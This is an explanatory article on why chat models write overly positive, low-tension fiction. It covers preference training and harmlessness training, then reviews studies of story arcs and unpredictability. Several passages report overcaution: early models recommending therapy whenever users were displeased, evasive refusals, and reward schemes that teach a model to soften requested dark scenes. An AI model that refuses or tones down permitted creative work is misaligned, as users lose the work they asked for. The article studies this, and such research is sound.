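# Harmlessness training and positivity bias in language-model fiction

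## How chat models are trained to be helpful and harmless

Positivity bias in language-model fiction is the tendency of chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write more positive stories than people write from the same prompt. The stories also often have mild villains and little tension, so readers are seldom unsure how anything important will turn out. The endings often settle every conflict and state the lesson. One suspected cause is harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. Other possible causes are helpfulness training and the preferences of the people and models that score the answers. All three act on a model through the same few training methods.

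### From base model to chat model

Developers begin by training a language model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. The result, called a base model, has learned only to predict text, and Anthropic likens it to a sophisticated autocomplete. A base model will continue a ghost story from its first page, but if it is given a request for a ghost story, it may well add a second request, as if continuing a list of writing prompts.

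Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining, and it has three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to produce such answers. In preference optimization, they train the model towards answers that raters chose over others. Raters are people who compare or score answers, and a language model that does this in their place is called an LLM judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running code.

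The example answers used in SFT and the responses that raters compare can both include stories, so SFT and preference optimization can shape fiction directly. Any effect of RLVR on fiction is likely to be a side effect, because a program can count the words in a story but cannot verify that the ending should have been sad. Many developers also add a content filter, a separate classifier that blocks text going into or out of the finished model without changing the model.

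### What preference training maximizes

The standard form of preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lays out its steps. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to the picks. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). With a gap of zero, raters choose each answer half the time. With a gap of 0.5, they choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%.

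In the last step, developers adjust the chat model to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, and π is the model in training, so π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. π₀ is the starting model, normally the SFT model, which stays fixed. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and E is the average of that score over the prompts and the answers π writes to them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The number β controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model.

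The penalty helps keep the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only on similar text. Rafailov and colleagues also point out that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The new odds between the answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β).

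Suppose a user asks for a story about two estranged sisters, and the starting model is equally likely to write an ending in which they reconcile or one in which they do not. If the reward model scores the reconciliation 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, the optimum favours the reconciliation by e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148 to 1. A score gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters preferring the reconciliation 62 times in 100, but a model at this optimum would write it more than 99 times in 100. With β at 1, the model would match the raters' 62%. Even if the starting model had favoured the unhappy ending ten to one, the optimum at β = 0.1 would still favour the reconciliation by about 15 to 1.

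The 0.5 is an assumption made for the example, and actual training can stop well short of the optimum. This objective also turns a slight preference into something close to a rule only when the preference points the same way on nearly every prompt. If raters like reconciliation in one kind of story and ruin in another, a good reward model learns the difference and the chat model can keep both.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and adjusts more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty is still implicit in DPO, because the method measures every change against the starting model. The arithmetic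 of the two sisters also applies to DPO.

### How harmlessness entered the training

Harmlessness enters the objective only through the score r. Between 2022 and 2023, developers published three ways to include it in that score.

Anthropic's first method used separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, the workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.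 Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so the scores reflected the intuitions of a fairly small group. The workers' choices agreed with the researchers' only about 63% of the time.

A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a single reward model on both sets of data, and it learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal of harmful requests. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models had recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. A flat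 refusal is easy to learn and already earns a high harmlessness score. Because the workers had picked out the worse replies, the data also gave little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem.

In that project, the divergence penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so small that the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. It therefore did very little to restrain the models from producing whatever the reward model scored highly. RLHF also made the models' text more positive about every racial and religious group in a standard sentiment test, although nobody had asked the workers to reward positive sentiment as such. The test did not involve stories, but it suggests that preference training can change the emotional tone of a model's writing without anyone intending it.

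Anthropic's second method replaced the harmlessness raters with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from a helpful-only model, one trained to follow requests without harmlessness training. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then told it to criticize each answer using a principle and rewrite it. One instruction was to rewrite the answer to "remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In a second stage, a language model compared pairs of answers against the principles, which numbered only about ten, and its choices became the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on this data and helpfulness data that still came from human raters.

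One aim of the method was to eliminate evasive replies, which crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded. A model trained this way should engage with a bad request and explain its objection. The instruction in the rewriting step makes sense for the experiment's prompts, which came from people trying to bait the model into harmful replies. It fits fiction less well, because applying it literally to a story about a murderer would remove the murder.

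*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, describes a third design, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta trained each on a mix of both kinds of data. The helpfulness model's data included safety comparisons, and the safety model's data was 90% safety and 10% helpfulness. The safety data included harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had collected.

### Current practice

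More recent documents from AI labs describe a move away from refusal as the main sign of safety. OpenAI made this change with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a failure of the older approach, in which OpenAI trained its o3 model to decide from the request alone whether to comply or refuse. The model gave full details when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, but refused outright when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

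Safe-completion training first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is the product of two scores, one between 0 and 1 for how far the answer complies with the safety policy and another for how helpful it is. An answer that clearly breaks the policy therefore gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" with good alternatives and a reasoned refusal.

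Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, was about as safe on other prompts, and was more helpful overall. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the rest included erotic content, hate speech and private data, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary storytelling.

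The reward could still affect stories, depending on how the safety scorer treats fiction. For example, a user might request a brutal interrogation scene. With invented scores, the full scene gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, a product of 0.54. A milder scene gets 0.7 and 1, a product of 0.7. A refusal with a polite alternative gets 0.3 and 1, a product of 0.3. The milder scene gets the highest reward, so the model learns softening, which means writing the requested story but toning down its dark content. If the full scene gets 1 for safety instead, it has the highest reward, at 0.9. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing points towards that second outcome, since its test is whether an answer would make real harm materially easier, and most violent scenes would not.

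Others besides OpenAI are working in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes a growing body of post-training research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

Anthropic has expanded its constitution from a list of principles into a long document that explains its reasons. When it published the new version in January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude models use the text to write training conversations, draft answers that follow it and rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. Laboratories rely on synthetic data partly because of cost. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were at first the only source of answers and judgements good enough to train on, until better models made synthetic data a far cheaper option.

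*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the current training method, which combines documents about the constitution, supervised fine-tuning on careful answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning environments, some of them specifically for harmlessness. The documents include fiction. In one experiment, the team trained a base model on 14 million tokens (short chunks of text) of machine-written stories in which an AI behaves well, and the model then misbehaved less in tests. The team did not measure how such training affects the stories a model writes.

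The same work offers some evidence that training in one setting affects behaviour in others. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma improved its conduct in quite different tests, where it acted on its own with software tools. The small set worked as well as one 28 times larger that imitated the tests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* claims more generally that training even a narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on the model's picture of itself. For example, a rule to always recommend professional help when emotions come up might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is the company's stated understanding rather than a finding about fiction, but it suggests how a rule meant for advice could also affect the short stories a model writes.

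### Three candidate causes

The first possible cause of positivity bias in fiction is harmlessness training. A model that has learned to avoid harmful answers may also tone down cruelty, danger and despair in stories, even when they could not hurt anyone.

The second is helpfulness training. A model that has learned to solve users' problems and satisfy them does the same for its characters and readers.

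The third is rater taste. The people and LLM judges who compare answers slightly favor warm, tidy stories over bleak or unresolved ones, and preference optimization amplifies that taste.

These explanations overlap because the scores behind them often mix helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's 2022 reward models combined the two in one score. Meta's separate reward models shared data, and OpenAI's helpfulness score gives credit for looking after the user's well-being. Suppose a rater reads the two endings to the story about the estranged sisters and picks the reconciliation. The rater may have found the other ending upsetting, thought the user would be happier with this one, or enjoyed it more. The training data record the same choice in each case.

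## Upbeat story arcs and happy endings

Researchers measure positivity bias in a story mainly by scoring how pleasant its emotions are from one sentence to the next, or by classifying the shape of the whole plot and noting how it ends. The most detailed study did both with film plots from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Plots in which the main character's life slowly falls apart had almost disappeared.

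### Measuring valence and story arcs

Valence is how positive or negative an expressed emotion is. Arousal is how intense it is, so terror and elation are both high in arousal but far apart in valence. Researchers often measure the two with a word list such as the NRC-VAD lexicon, which gives about 20,000 English words a score between 0 and 1 on each scale, based on people's ratings.

The simplest method looks up the sentiment of the story's own words. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), a paper on why fiction is hard for AI systems, describes scoring individual words or segments and smoothing the scores into a curve. A plain lookup makes mistakes such as counting the "happy" in "not happy" as positive.

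Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, scored the main character's feelings instead. They had GPT-4 identify the main character and give three adjectives for that character's emotions in each sentence, then looked up the adjectives in the lexicon and averaged the scores. The table below applies their method to a four-sentence story, with invented scores in place of the lexicon's.

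| Sentence | Adjectives and scores | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Nora opens her own bakery. | proud 0.9, hopeful 0.9, nervous 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A fire destroys it within a month. | horrified 0.1, helpless 0.1, angry 0.1 | 0.1 |
| She spends the winter sleeping in her car. | lonely 0.2, tired 0.3, ashamed 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A neighbour lends her a kitchen and she bakes again. | grateful 0.9, relieved 0.9, hopeful 0.9 | 0.9 |

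The scores start high, drop and recover. If Nora instead sells her ovens and feels defeated in the last sentence, for a valence of 0.1, the curve ends at the bottom and the story's average falls from about 0.48 to 0.28. In a story of 38 sentences, the average length in the study, the same change would move the average by only 0.02. A long story can therefore have nearly the same average valence whether it ends happily or miserably, which is why researchers also look at its shape.

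A story arc is the rise and fall of the main character's fortune from beginning to end. Tian and colleagues used seven types of arc, which derive from a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut.

| Arc | Course of the main character's fortune | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | a gradual rise | good |
| Man in a Hole | a fall, then a recovery | good |
| Double Man in a Hole | two falls, each with a recovery | good |
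| Cinderella | a rise, a fall, then a large rise | good |
| Riches to Rags | a gradual fall | bad |
| Icarus | a rise, then a sharp fall | bad |
| Oedipus | a fall, a rise, then a large fall | bad |

Nora's story is a Man in a Hole in its first version and close to Riches to Rags in its second. But fortune and feeling do not always move together. A woman whose business partner is quietly robbing her may feel cheerful while her fortune sinks. A reader would notice this, but it would not show up in scores based on a word list. Tian and colleagues had readers label the arcs.

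### GPT-4's versions of 819 films

Tian and colleagues collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out well-known films that GPT-4 might have memorized. They reworded each title and the opening sentences, replacing names and other identifying details, and gave these to GPT-4 with the genre. GPT-4 then wrote its own synopsis of about the same length. Sixteen annotators, who had studied English at university or had experience analyzing stories, read 440 of the human and machine synopses, and three of them labelled each one. Their agreement on the arcs was fairly good, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

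Riches to Rags arcs made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Oedipus arcs made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Rags to Riches arcs were more common in GPT-4's synopses, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% in the human ones. If GPT-4 wrote about half of the 440 synopses, around three of its stories were Riches to Rags, compared with roughly thirty of the human ones.

Man in a Hole, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again, was the most common arc in both groups, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. Some of the bias is therefore a human habit that the model exaggerates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the human films contained three times as many Riches to Rags plots (a gradual fall) as Rags to Riches plots (a gradual rise). If GPT-4 had only exaggerated what was common, Rags to Riches should have become even rarer, but GPT-4 used it ten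 times as often as Riches to Rags.

The horror film *The Dark and the Wicked* is one of the paper's examples. In the human synopsis, a brother and sister return to the family farm, where their father is dying. Their mother hangs herself, a demon tricks the brother into cutting his own throat, and the synopsis ends with the demon taking the sister too. In GPT-4's version, the siblings discover that their family is cursed because their ancestors stole land from Native Americans. They make amends, their father's breathing steadies, and the neighbours help to restore the ranch. The annotators labelled the human plot Riches to Rags and GPT-4's plot Man in a Hole.

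The annotators also marked where five turning points fell: the opportunity that starts the plot, the change of plans that sets its goal, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. The first three came at about the same place in both groups, but GPT-4's major setbacks and climaxes came earlier. In the human horror synopsis, the climax is sentence 28 of 32. In GPT-4's, it is sentence 22 of 31, and the remaining nine describe peaceful nights, grateful locals and a sunset.

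The sentence scores are consistent with this. GPT-4's synopses had higher valence and lower arousal than the human ones, and both gaps widened from the middle of the story to the end. Tian and colleagues treat arousal as a sign of suspense. When a model introduces the worst setback briefly and resolves it quickly, little suspense remains in the second half.

These curves are based on adjectives that GPT-4 supplied. It may label emotions differently from people, and it may label its own prose differently from human prose. The arc shares do not have this problem because human readers assigned the labels.

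The study also tested only one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and only on synopses. The human synopses summarized finished films, while GPT-4 had to invent a plot and summarize it in one go, which may favour simpler plots. Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have pushed the model towards a positive, helpful stance, but they did not compare GPT-4 with its base model. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes a similar comparison across the training stages of the open OLMo models.

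### Asking for an unhappy ending

A model might write happy endings because it cannot write any other kind, or because they are its default. Tian and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 which arc to write. The prompt specified the number of major rises and falls and the main character's situation at the start and end.

GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54% of the time on average. Its success rate was highest for Man in a Hole (71%), Icarus (67%) and Oedipus (64%), followed by Rags to Riches (57%) and Double Man in a Hole (54%). It was lowest for Cinderella and Riches to Rags (both 33%).

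The paper concludes that GPT-4 has difficulty with negative plots, among others, but its results only partly support this. The average success rate was 55% for the three arcs that end badly and 54% for the four that end well. The paper also lists Riches to Rags and Oedipus as easy to confuse, so some stories that failed as Riches to Rags may still have ended in ruin. Oedipus plots rose from under 2% of GPT-4's stories to 64% when the prompt asked for them, so their rarity otherwise looks much more like a default than an inability.

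Stories requested as tragedies could still end on a consoling note. An annotator described one in which nearly everyone suffers a life-altering tragedy and the main character goes to jail, but which closes with the observation that "sometimes, the deepest falls lead to the most poignant tales". The annotator disliked this ending so much that they chose the stories GPT-4 had written without arc instructions.

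Telling GPT-4 to plan a story's turning points also helped. In another experiment, it wrote one story from an ordinary outline and another from an outline in which it had to plan the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. For a third, the researchers supplied a setback and climax from a human story. Annotators ranked the ordinary version last for suspense in 82% of comparisons. They ranked the version with GPT-4's own turning points first 48% of the time and the version with the human ones first 46% of the time, so the model could invent a serious setback when told to plan one.

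Tian and colleagues also suspected that models write weak plots because they understand plots poorly. When they had five models label the arcs of existing stories, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 matched the annotators' label somewhat more than 35% of the time. Guessing would give 14%, and people did better than any of the models. Poor comprehension could explain why GPT-4 often failed to write the arc it was asked for. It explains the default to upbeat arcs less well, since a model that only confused the arcs would not be expected to make nearly all its mistakes in the cheerful direction.

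Later work also found that models can follow a requested arc. In *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), a project on generating video game levels, researchers requested stories with six standard emotional arcs, including one that falls, rises and falls again. The stories' valence, as measured by a separate emotion classifier, closely matched the requested arcs. *SENSE* (2026), which describes a system for writing branching visual novels, reports that valence rose or fell as instructed, while arousal stayed largely at the model's usual level. The paper attributes this to models interpreting "rise" and "fall" as referring only to valence. A user who asks for a sad ending may therefore get one without the story becoming more intense.

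In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5 plans stories. They gave the model 200 possible story elements and had it pick the 20 most useful for a single story. In one condition they told it to be a hopeful writer who leaves readers uplifted, and in another a cynical writer who exposes futility. GPT-5 made sharply different choices in the two conditions, though they were about equally consistent and varied in each. It wrote no stories in this experiment, so a bleak plan might still have produced a milder story.

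### One plot for 236 countries

Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4 a genre and an opening, but Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, gave gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, only a length and a nationality. Their prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", with the slot filled by a word such as "Norwegian" or "Angolan". They ran it 50 times for each of 236 countries, producing 11,800 stories.

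Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city and learns that the community is losing touch with its past, or that a developer wants to tear down the old buildings. She organizes a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, a young woman in a village by a fjord meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she restores the balance by rallying the village or coming to terms with herself. Twenty of those 50 stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

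Even stories about war usually end happily. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, support grows abroad, a peace agreement follows, and the villagers go home. The set has exceptions, including another Palestinian story that ends with soldiers returning, rifles raised, and the heroine aware that the struggle will go on.

Rettberg based the finding about plot on a close reading of the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and a sample of many others, rather than on counts. The article was still awaiting peer review when it appeared. The researchers also ran an emotion classifier, but only on 50-word summaries written by gpt-4o-mini, and the classifier had been trained on Twitter posts and had no neutral category. The study is good evidence that one model repeated one comforting plot. But the researchers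 did not collect human stories from the same prompt, so the study cannot show how much more comforting that plot is than what people would have written.

The plot may have come from human stories. Rettberg and Wigers note that the plot closely resembles a Hallmark film without the romance, and cite a *New York Times* count in which the heroine returned to her home town in 40% of 424 Hallmark films. They also suspect that alignment training and the filtering of training data removed some of the conflict, but their method cannot separate these three influences.

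### How much the prompt contributes

Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the sameness, and it probably caused some of it. A request for a "Norwegian story" encourages fjords, folklore and heritage, and it doesn't suggest a conflict. Small changes in the wording also had large effects. Without the word "potential", gpt-4o-mini usually wrote in each country's own language, and in early tests it had often summarized existing novels.

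In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used even barer prompts, such as "Write a story." They collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and about half had a lighthouse.

These stories are as repetitive as gpt-4o-mini's, but they feature a lighthouse keeper instead of a heroine returning home. The prompt therefore strongly influences which stock plot a model produces. It does not explain why the model produces a stock plot at all, and Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. They counted names, jobs and places rather than emotions, so their figures do not measure how the stories end.

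Studies with more specific prompts still found a positive tilt. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with people who had answered the same story prompts on Reddit. The model's stories were more positive and less active, and they varied less on both measures. Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, asked 250 people and two OpenAI models to continue a story in which someone falls in love with an artificial human. The people wrote in 2019, before they could have used a chat model. Only the people's stories took up themes such as loneliness, loss, obsession and violence.

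Loneliness appeared in 25 of the 250 human stories and grief in 11. At the same rates, the 80 stories from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have included about eight on loneliness and three or four on grief, but they included none on either. Chance is unlikely to explain the absence of loneliness, but it could more easily explain the absence of grief.

A prompt with little detail can explain much of the repetition in Rettberg and Wigers's stories, and perhaps the festivals. But the positive tilt also appears when the prompt supplies the opening of a horror film or an idea from Reddit, so sparse prompts cannot explain the tilt in general.

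### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly reach similar conclusions, though they measure different things. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science fiction stories by models and humans. Relationships were more positive in the models' stories, and hostile relationships formed sparser networks. The paper calls this a positivity bias, but a story with friendly characters can still end unhappily.

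*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) examined the endings of stories from eight models in four families. Most human stories left something about their characters unresolved, while the models' characters more often reached a definite conclusion. *StoryScope* (2026) found that protagonists drove the resolution more often in AI fiction. Neither result shows that the endings were happy, because a story can also resolve unhappily.

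*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), in which people and a model took turns writing a story, found the smallest gap. On a scale where zero is neutral, the model's turns had an average valence of 0.004 and the users' −0.089. The difference is statistically clear but small, at less than a quarter of the usual spread between turns. Co-writing may hide a stronger positive default, because each turn's valence tended to follow that of the turn before, and a bleak paragraph gives the model a cue that a one-line prompt does not.

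None of these studies found that models write darker stories than people, but none counted story arcs, and a repeat of Tian and colleagues' count with models from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. *The AI Fiction Paradox* describes AI stories as "homogeneously positive", but its source is still the work on GPT-4. It is reasonable to expect current models to favor positive stories, especially when the prompt leaves the ending open. It is unknown how often they now write stories in which a character's life simply gets worse, and the 1.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of this.

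## Low tension and tidy resolutions

A story can be cheerful and still be tense. Suppose a retired magician and her friends break into a museum to take back a painting that its director cheated her out of. The jokes are good and the friends adore each other, so the valence is high, but the tension is also high because the guard will be back in four minutes. A story about a man who sits in a rented room, watching the rain and regretting his life until it gets dark, has low valence and almost no tension, because nothing is at stake.

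Tension is a reader's uncertainty about an outcome that matters in the story. Lehne and Koelsch (2015), in *Toward a general psychological model of tension and suspense*, propose that it begins when an unsettling event makes people anticipate several outcomes, and that it grows with the difference in how desirable those outcomes are. On an invented scale of desirability from −1 to 1, the magician's possible outcomes are recovering her painting (0.9) and going to prison (−0.9), a gap of 1.8. The man's are going to bed (−0.6) and staying in his chair (−0.7), a gap of 0.1.

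Suspense does not require unpleasant material. *The Impact of Context on Affective Norms*, a study of how word ratings relate to suspense, found that unpleasant words were associated with slightly more suspense, but that adding valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is) did not significantly improve its statistical model. Its examples of possible sources of suspense include both the promise of a kiss and a loose bolt in an aeroplane's wheel.

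A chat model could therefore fail at one of the two and not the other, writing warm stories full of danger or grim ones whose outcome is never in doubt. Tian and colleagues' arousal curves cannot fully settle which of these happens, because a character may sob through a scene whose outcome the reader has already guessed. A measure of tension has to account for what the reader still expects to happen.

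### Guessing the ending 100 times

*Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (Wilmot and Keller, 2020) compared two ways of predicting people's suspense ratings, one based on how unexpected the latest event was and the other on how the story might continue. A measure of the second, forward-looking kind predicted the ratings best and came close to human accuracy.

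Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, also look ahead, but to the story's ending. To compute their 100-Endings metric, they stop after each sentence from 10% to 99% of the way through a story, except very short ones. At each stop, a forecasting model, Qwen3-32B, receives the text so far and predicts the ending in two or three sentences. It does this 100 times independently, with a setting that makes its answers vary.

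A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then judges whether each prediction matches the actual rest of the story, answering yes or no. The no-rate at each stop is the share of predictions that miss, so if 85 of the 100 miss, it is 0.85. A story's mean no-rate is the average over all the stops, and its late no-rate is the average over the last fifth of the story.

The metric also measures how much of a peak remains afterward. If the no-rate reaches 0.8 when a stranger knocks at the door and falls to 0.2 within the next ten stops, the story has retained 25% of the peak. Low retention means that the story resolves its questions soon after they arise.

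In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", one of the paper's examples, a married man walks a woman home, and she invites him up to her small apartment. Nothing happens between them, but 91% of the way through the story, 45 of the 100 predictions are still wrong, including one in which he pulls her towards him. The reader cannot be sure how the evening will end, even though nobody is in physical danger.

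### Scores for professional, amateur and model fiction

Sui and colleagues applied the metric to four groups of stories of up to 5,000 words. The professional group had 261 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. The two amateur groups had 100 stories each, one from Tell Me a Story, a dataset from a guided writing project, and the other from StoryStar, a public website. The last group had 320 stories by the top ten models on EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard, where every model gets the same 32 prompts.

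| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Peak retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Top ten models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The models' stories had the lowest tension of any group on all three measures, although the LLM judge on EQ-Bench had scored them above the *New Yorker* stories. The mean no-rates of the models and the StoryStar amateurs are close. The larger difference is near the end of a story, where about 61 of 100 predictions are still wrong for a *New Yorker* story, compared with about 22 for a model's.

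Length explains part of this gap. The *New Yorker* stories averaged about 3,400 words and the models' about 1,400. After Sui and colleagues adjusted for word count, the models' mean no-rate was still about 0.10 below *The New Yorker*'s. They did not make the same adjustment for the late no-rate, which tends to rise with length in all four groups. Among stories of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 words, the late no-rate was 0.325 for *The New Yorker*, 0.222 for the models and 0.202 for StoryStar, whose writers are amateurs. The gap between *The New Yorker* and the models was much smaller at that length than across all stories.

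The models also differ. GPT-5.2 had a mean no-rate of 0.694 and a late no-rate of 0.329, about the same as the amateurs in Tell Me a Story. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 0.606 and 0.137. GPT-5.2 wrote longer stories than most of the other models, which may have raised its rates.

### What the no-rate can miss

Predictability is only part of tension. The man in the rented room might finally wind his watch, or write a letter and tear it up. Few forecasts would name the right act, so the vignette could get a high no-rate even though no reader cares which he does. By contrast, readers of the heist may be fairly sure that the magician will get away and still feel tense about the guard, but every correct guess would count against the story on this metric. Sui and colleagues describe unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for tension, and they note that an incoherent story can also be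 hard to predict.

In a small comparison with human readers, five humanities scholars rated the tension of six stories. Stories with a higher no-rate tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.66), but with only six stories, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.156). The scholars agreed with the metric on each of the five pairs with the largest gaps in score. Because models wrote all six stories, the test cannot show whether readers would also find the *New Yorker* stories more tense than the models'.

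Three of the scholars also repeated the judging model's task on 600 predictions. When two of them agreed on a prediction, the judge gave the same answer 68% of the time. Two scholars agreed with each other 71% of the time. The judge was weakest in the last third of the stories, where people agreed with each other most. This makes the no-rate less reliable in the part of the stories where it differs most between models and professionals.

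The judge's instructions also make it harder to separate tension from valence. The paper's main text describes a strict standard that requires a prediction to match the events of the real ending. But the prompt in the appendix has the judge accept a prediction if similar events unfold or "the emotional arc matches". If most model stories end warmly, and the forecasting model also tends to predict warm endings, some predictions may pass because they got the mood right. Part of the low tension score could then be positivity bias measured a second time.

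One comparison in the paper fits this suspicion. For love stories, the models' mean no-rate was 0.564 and *The New Yorker*'s was 0.746. For horror, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.665 and 0.680. Unlike horror stories, romances have an obvious happy ending to guess. However, the *New Yorker* horror group contained only five stories, so this is weak evidence. Rerunning the metric with a judge that ignores mood would be a better test.

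### Raising tension with a plan

Sui and colleagues also built a writing pipeline to raise tension. Claude Sonnet first reads or recalls a respected short story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", and breaks it into seven scenes, noting the action, the technique and what makes each scene memorable. It then adapts these scenes into a detailed plan for a new story. For each scene, the plan sets out what the reader learns, what is withheld, where the tension comes from and how the stakes rise. Finally, the model writes the story from the plan.

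The team tried this with three models on the 32 EQ-Bench prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is for stories the model wrote directly from the prompt, and the second is for stories from the pipeline.

| Model | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 → 0.749 | 0.137 → 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 → 0.697 | 0.185 → 0.296 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 → 0.740 | 0.329 → 0.443 |

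All of these gains are statistically significant except the rise in GPT-5.2's mean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly reached *The New Yorker*'s mean of 0.765. Its late no-rate more than doubled, but that closed only about 43% of the gap. Leaving out the first step did not detectably change the scores, so it seems that the detailed plan produces most of the gains and that the model does not need a famous story to imitate.

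In one prompt, a famous actor hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop and talks to its unimpressed owner. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the story directly, the owner teases him, then invites him into the back room for tea and tells him he has given an honest answer. This happens 64% of the way through, after which the no-rate drops to 0.29 and keeps falling. In the pipeline version, the two part without mentioning the attraction, and the owner notices a mistake in her ledger and waits a moment before correcting it. The no-rate stays above 0.85 until 85% of the way through.

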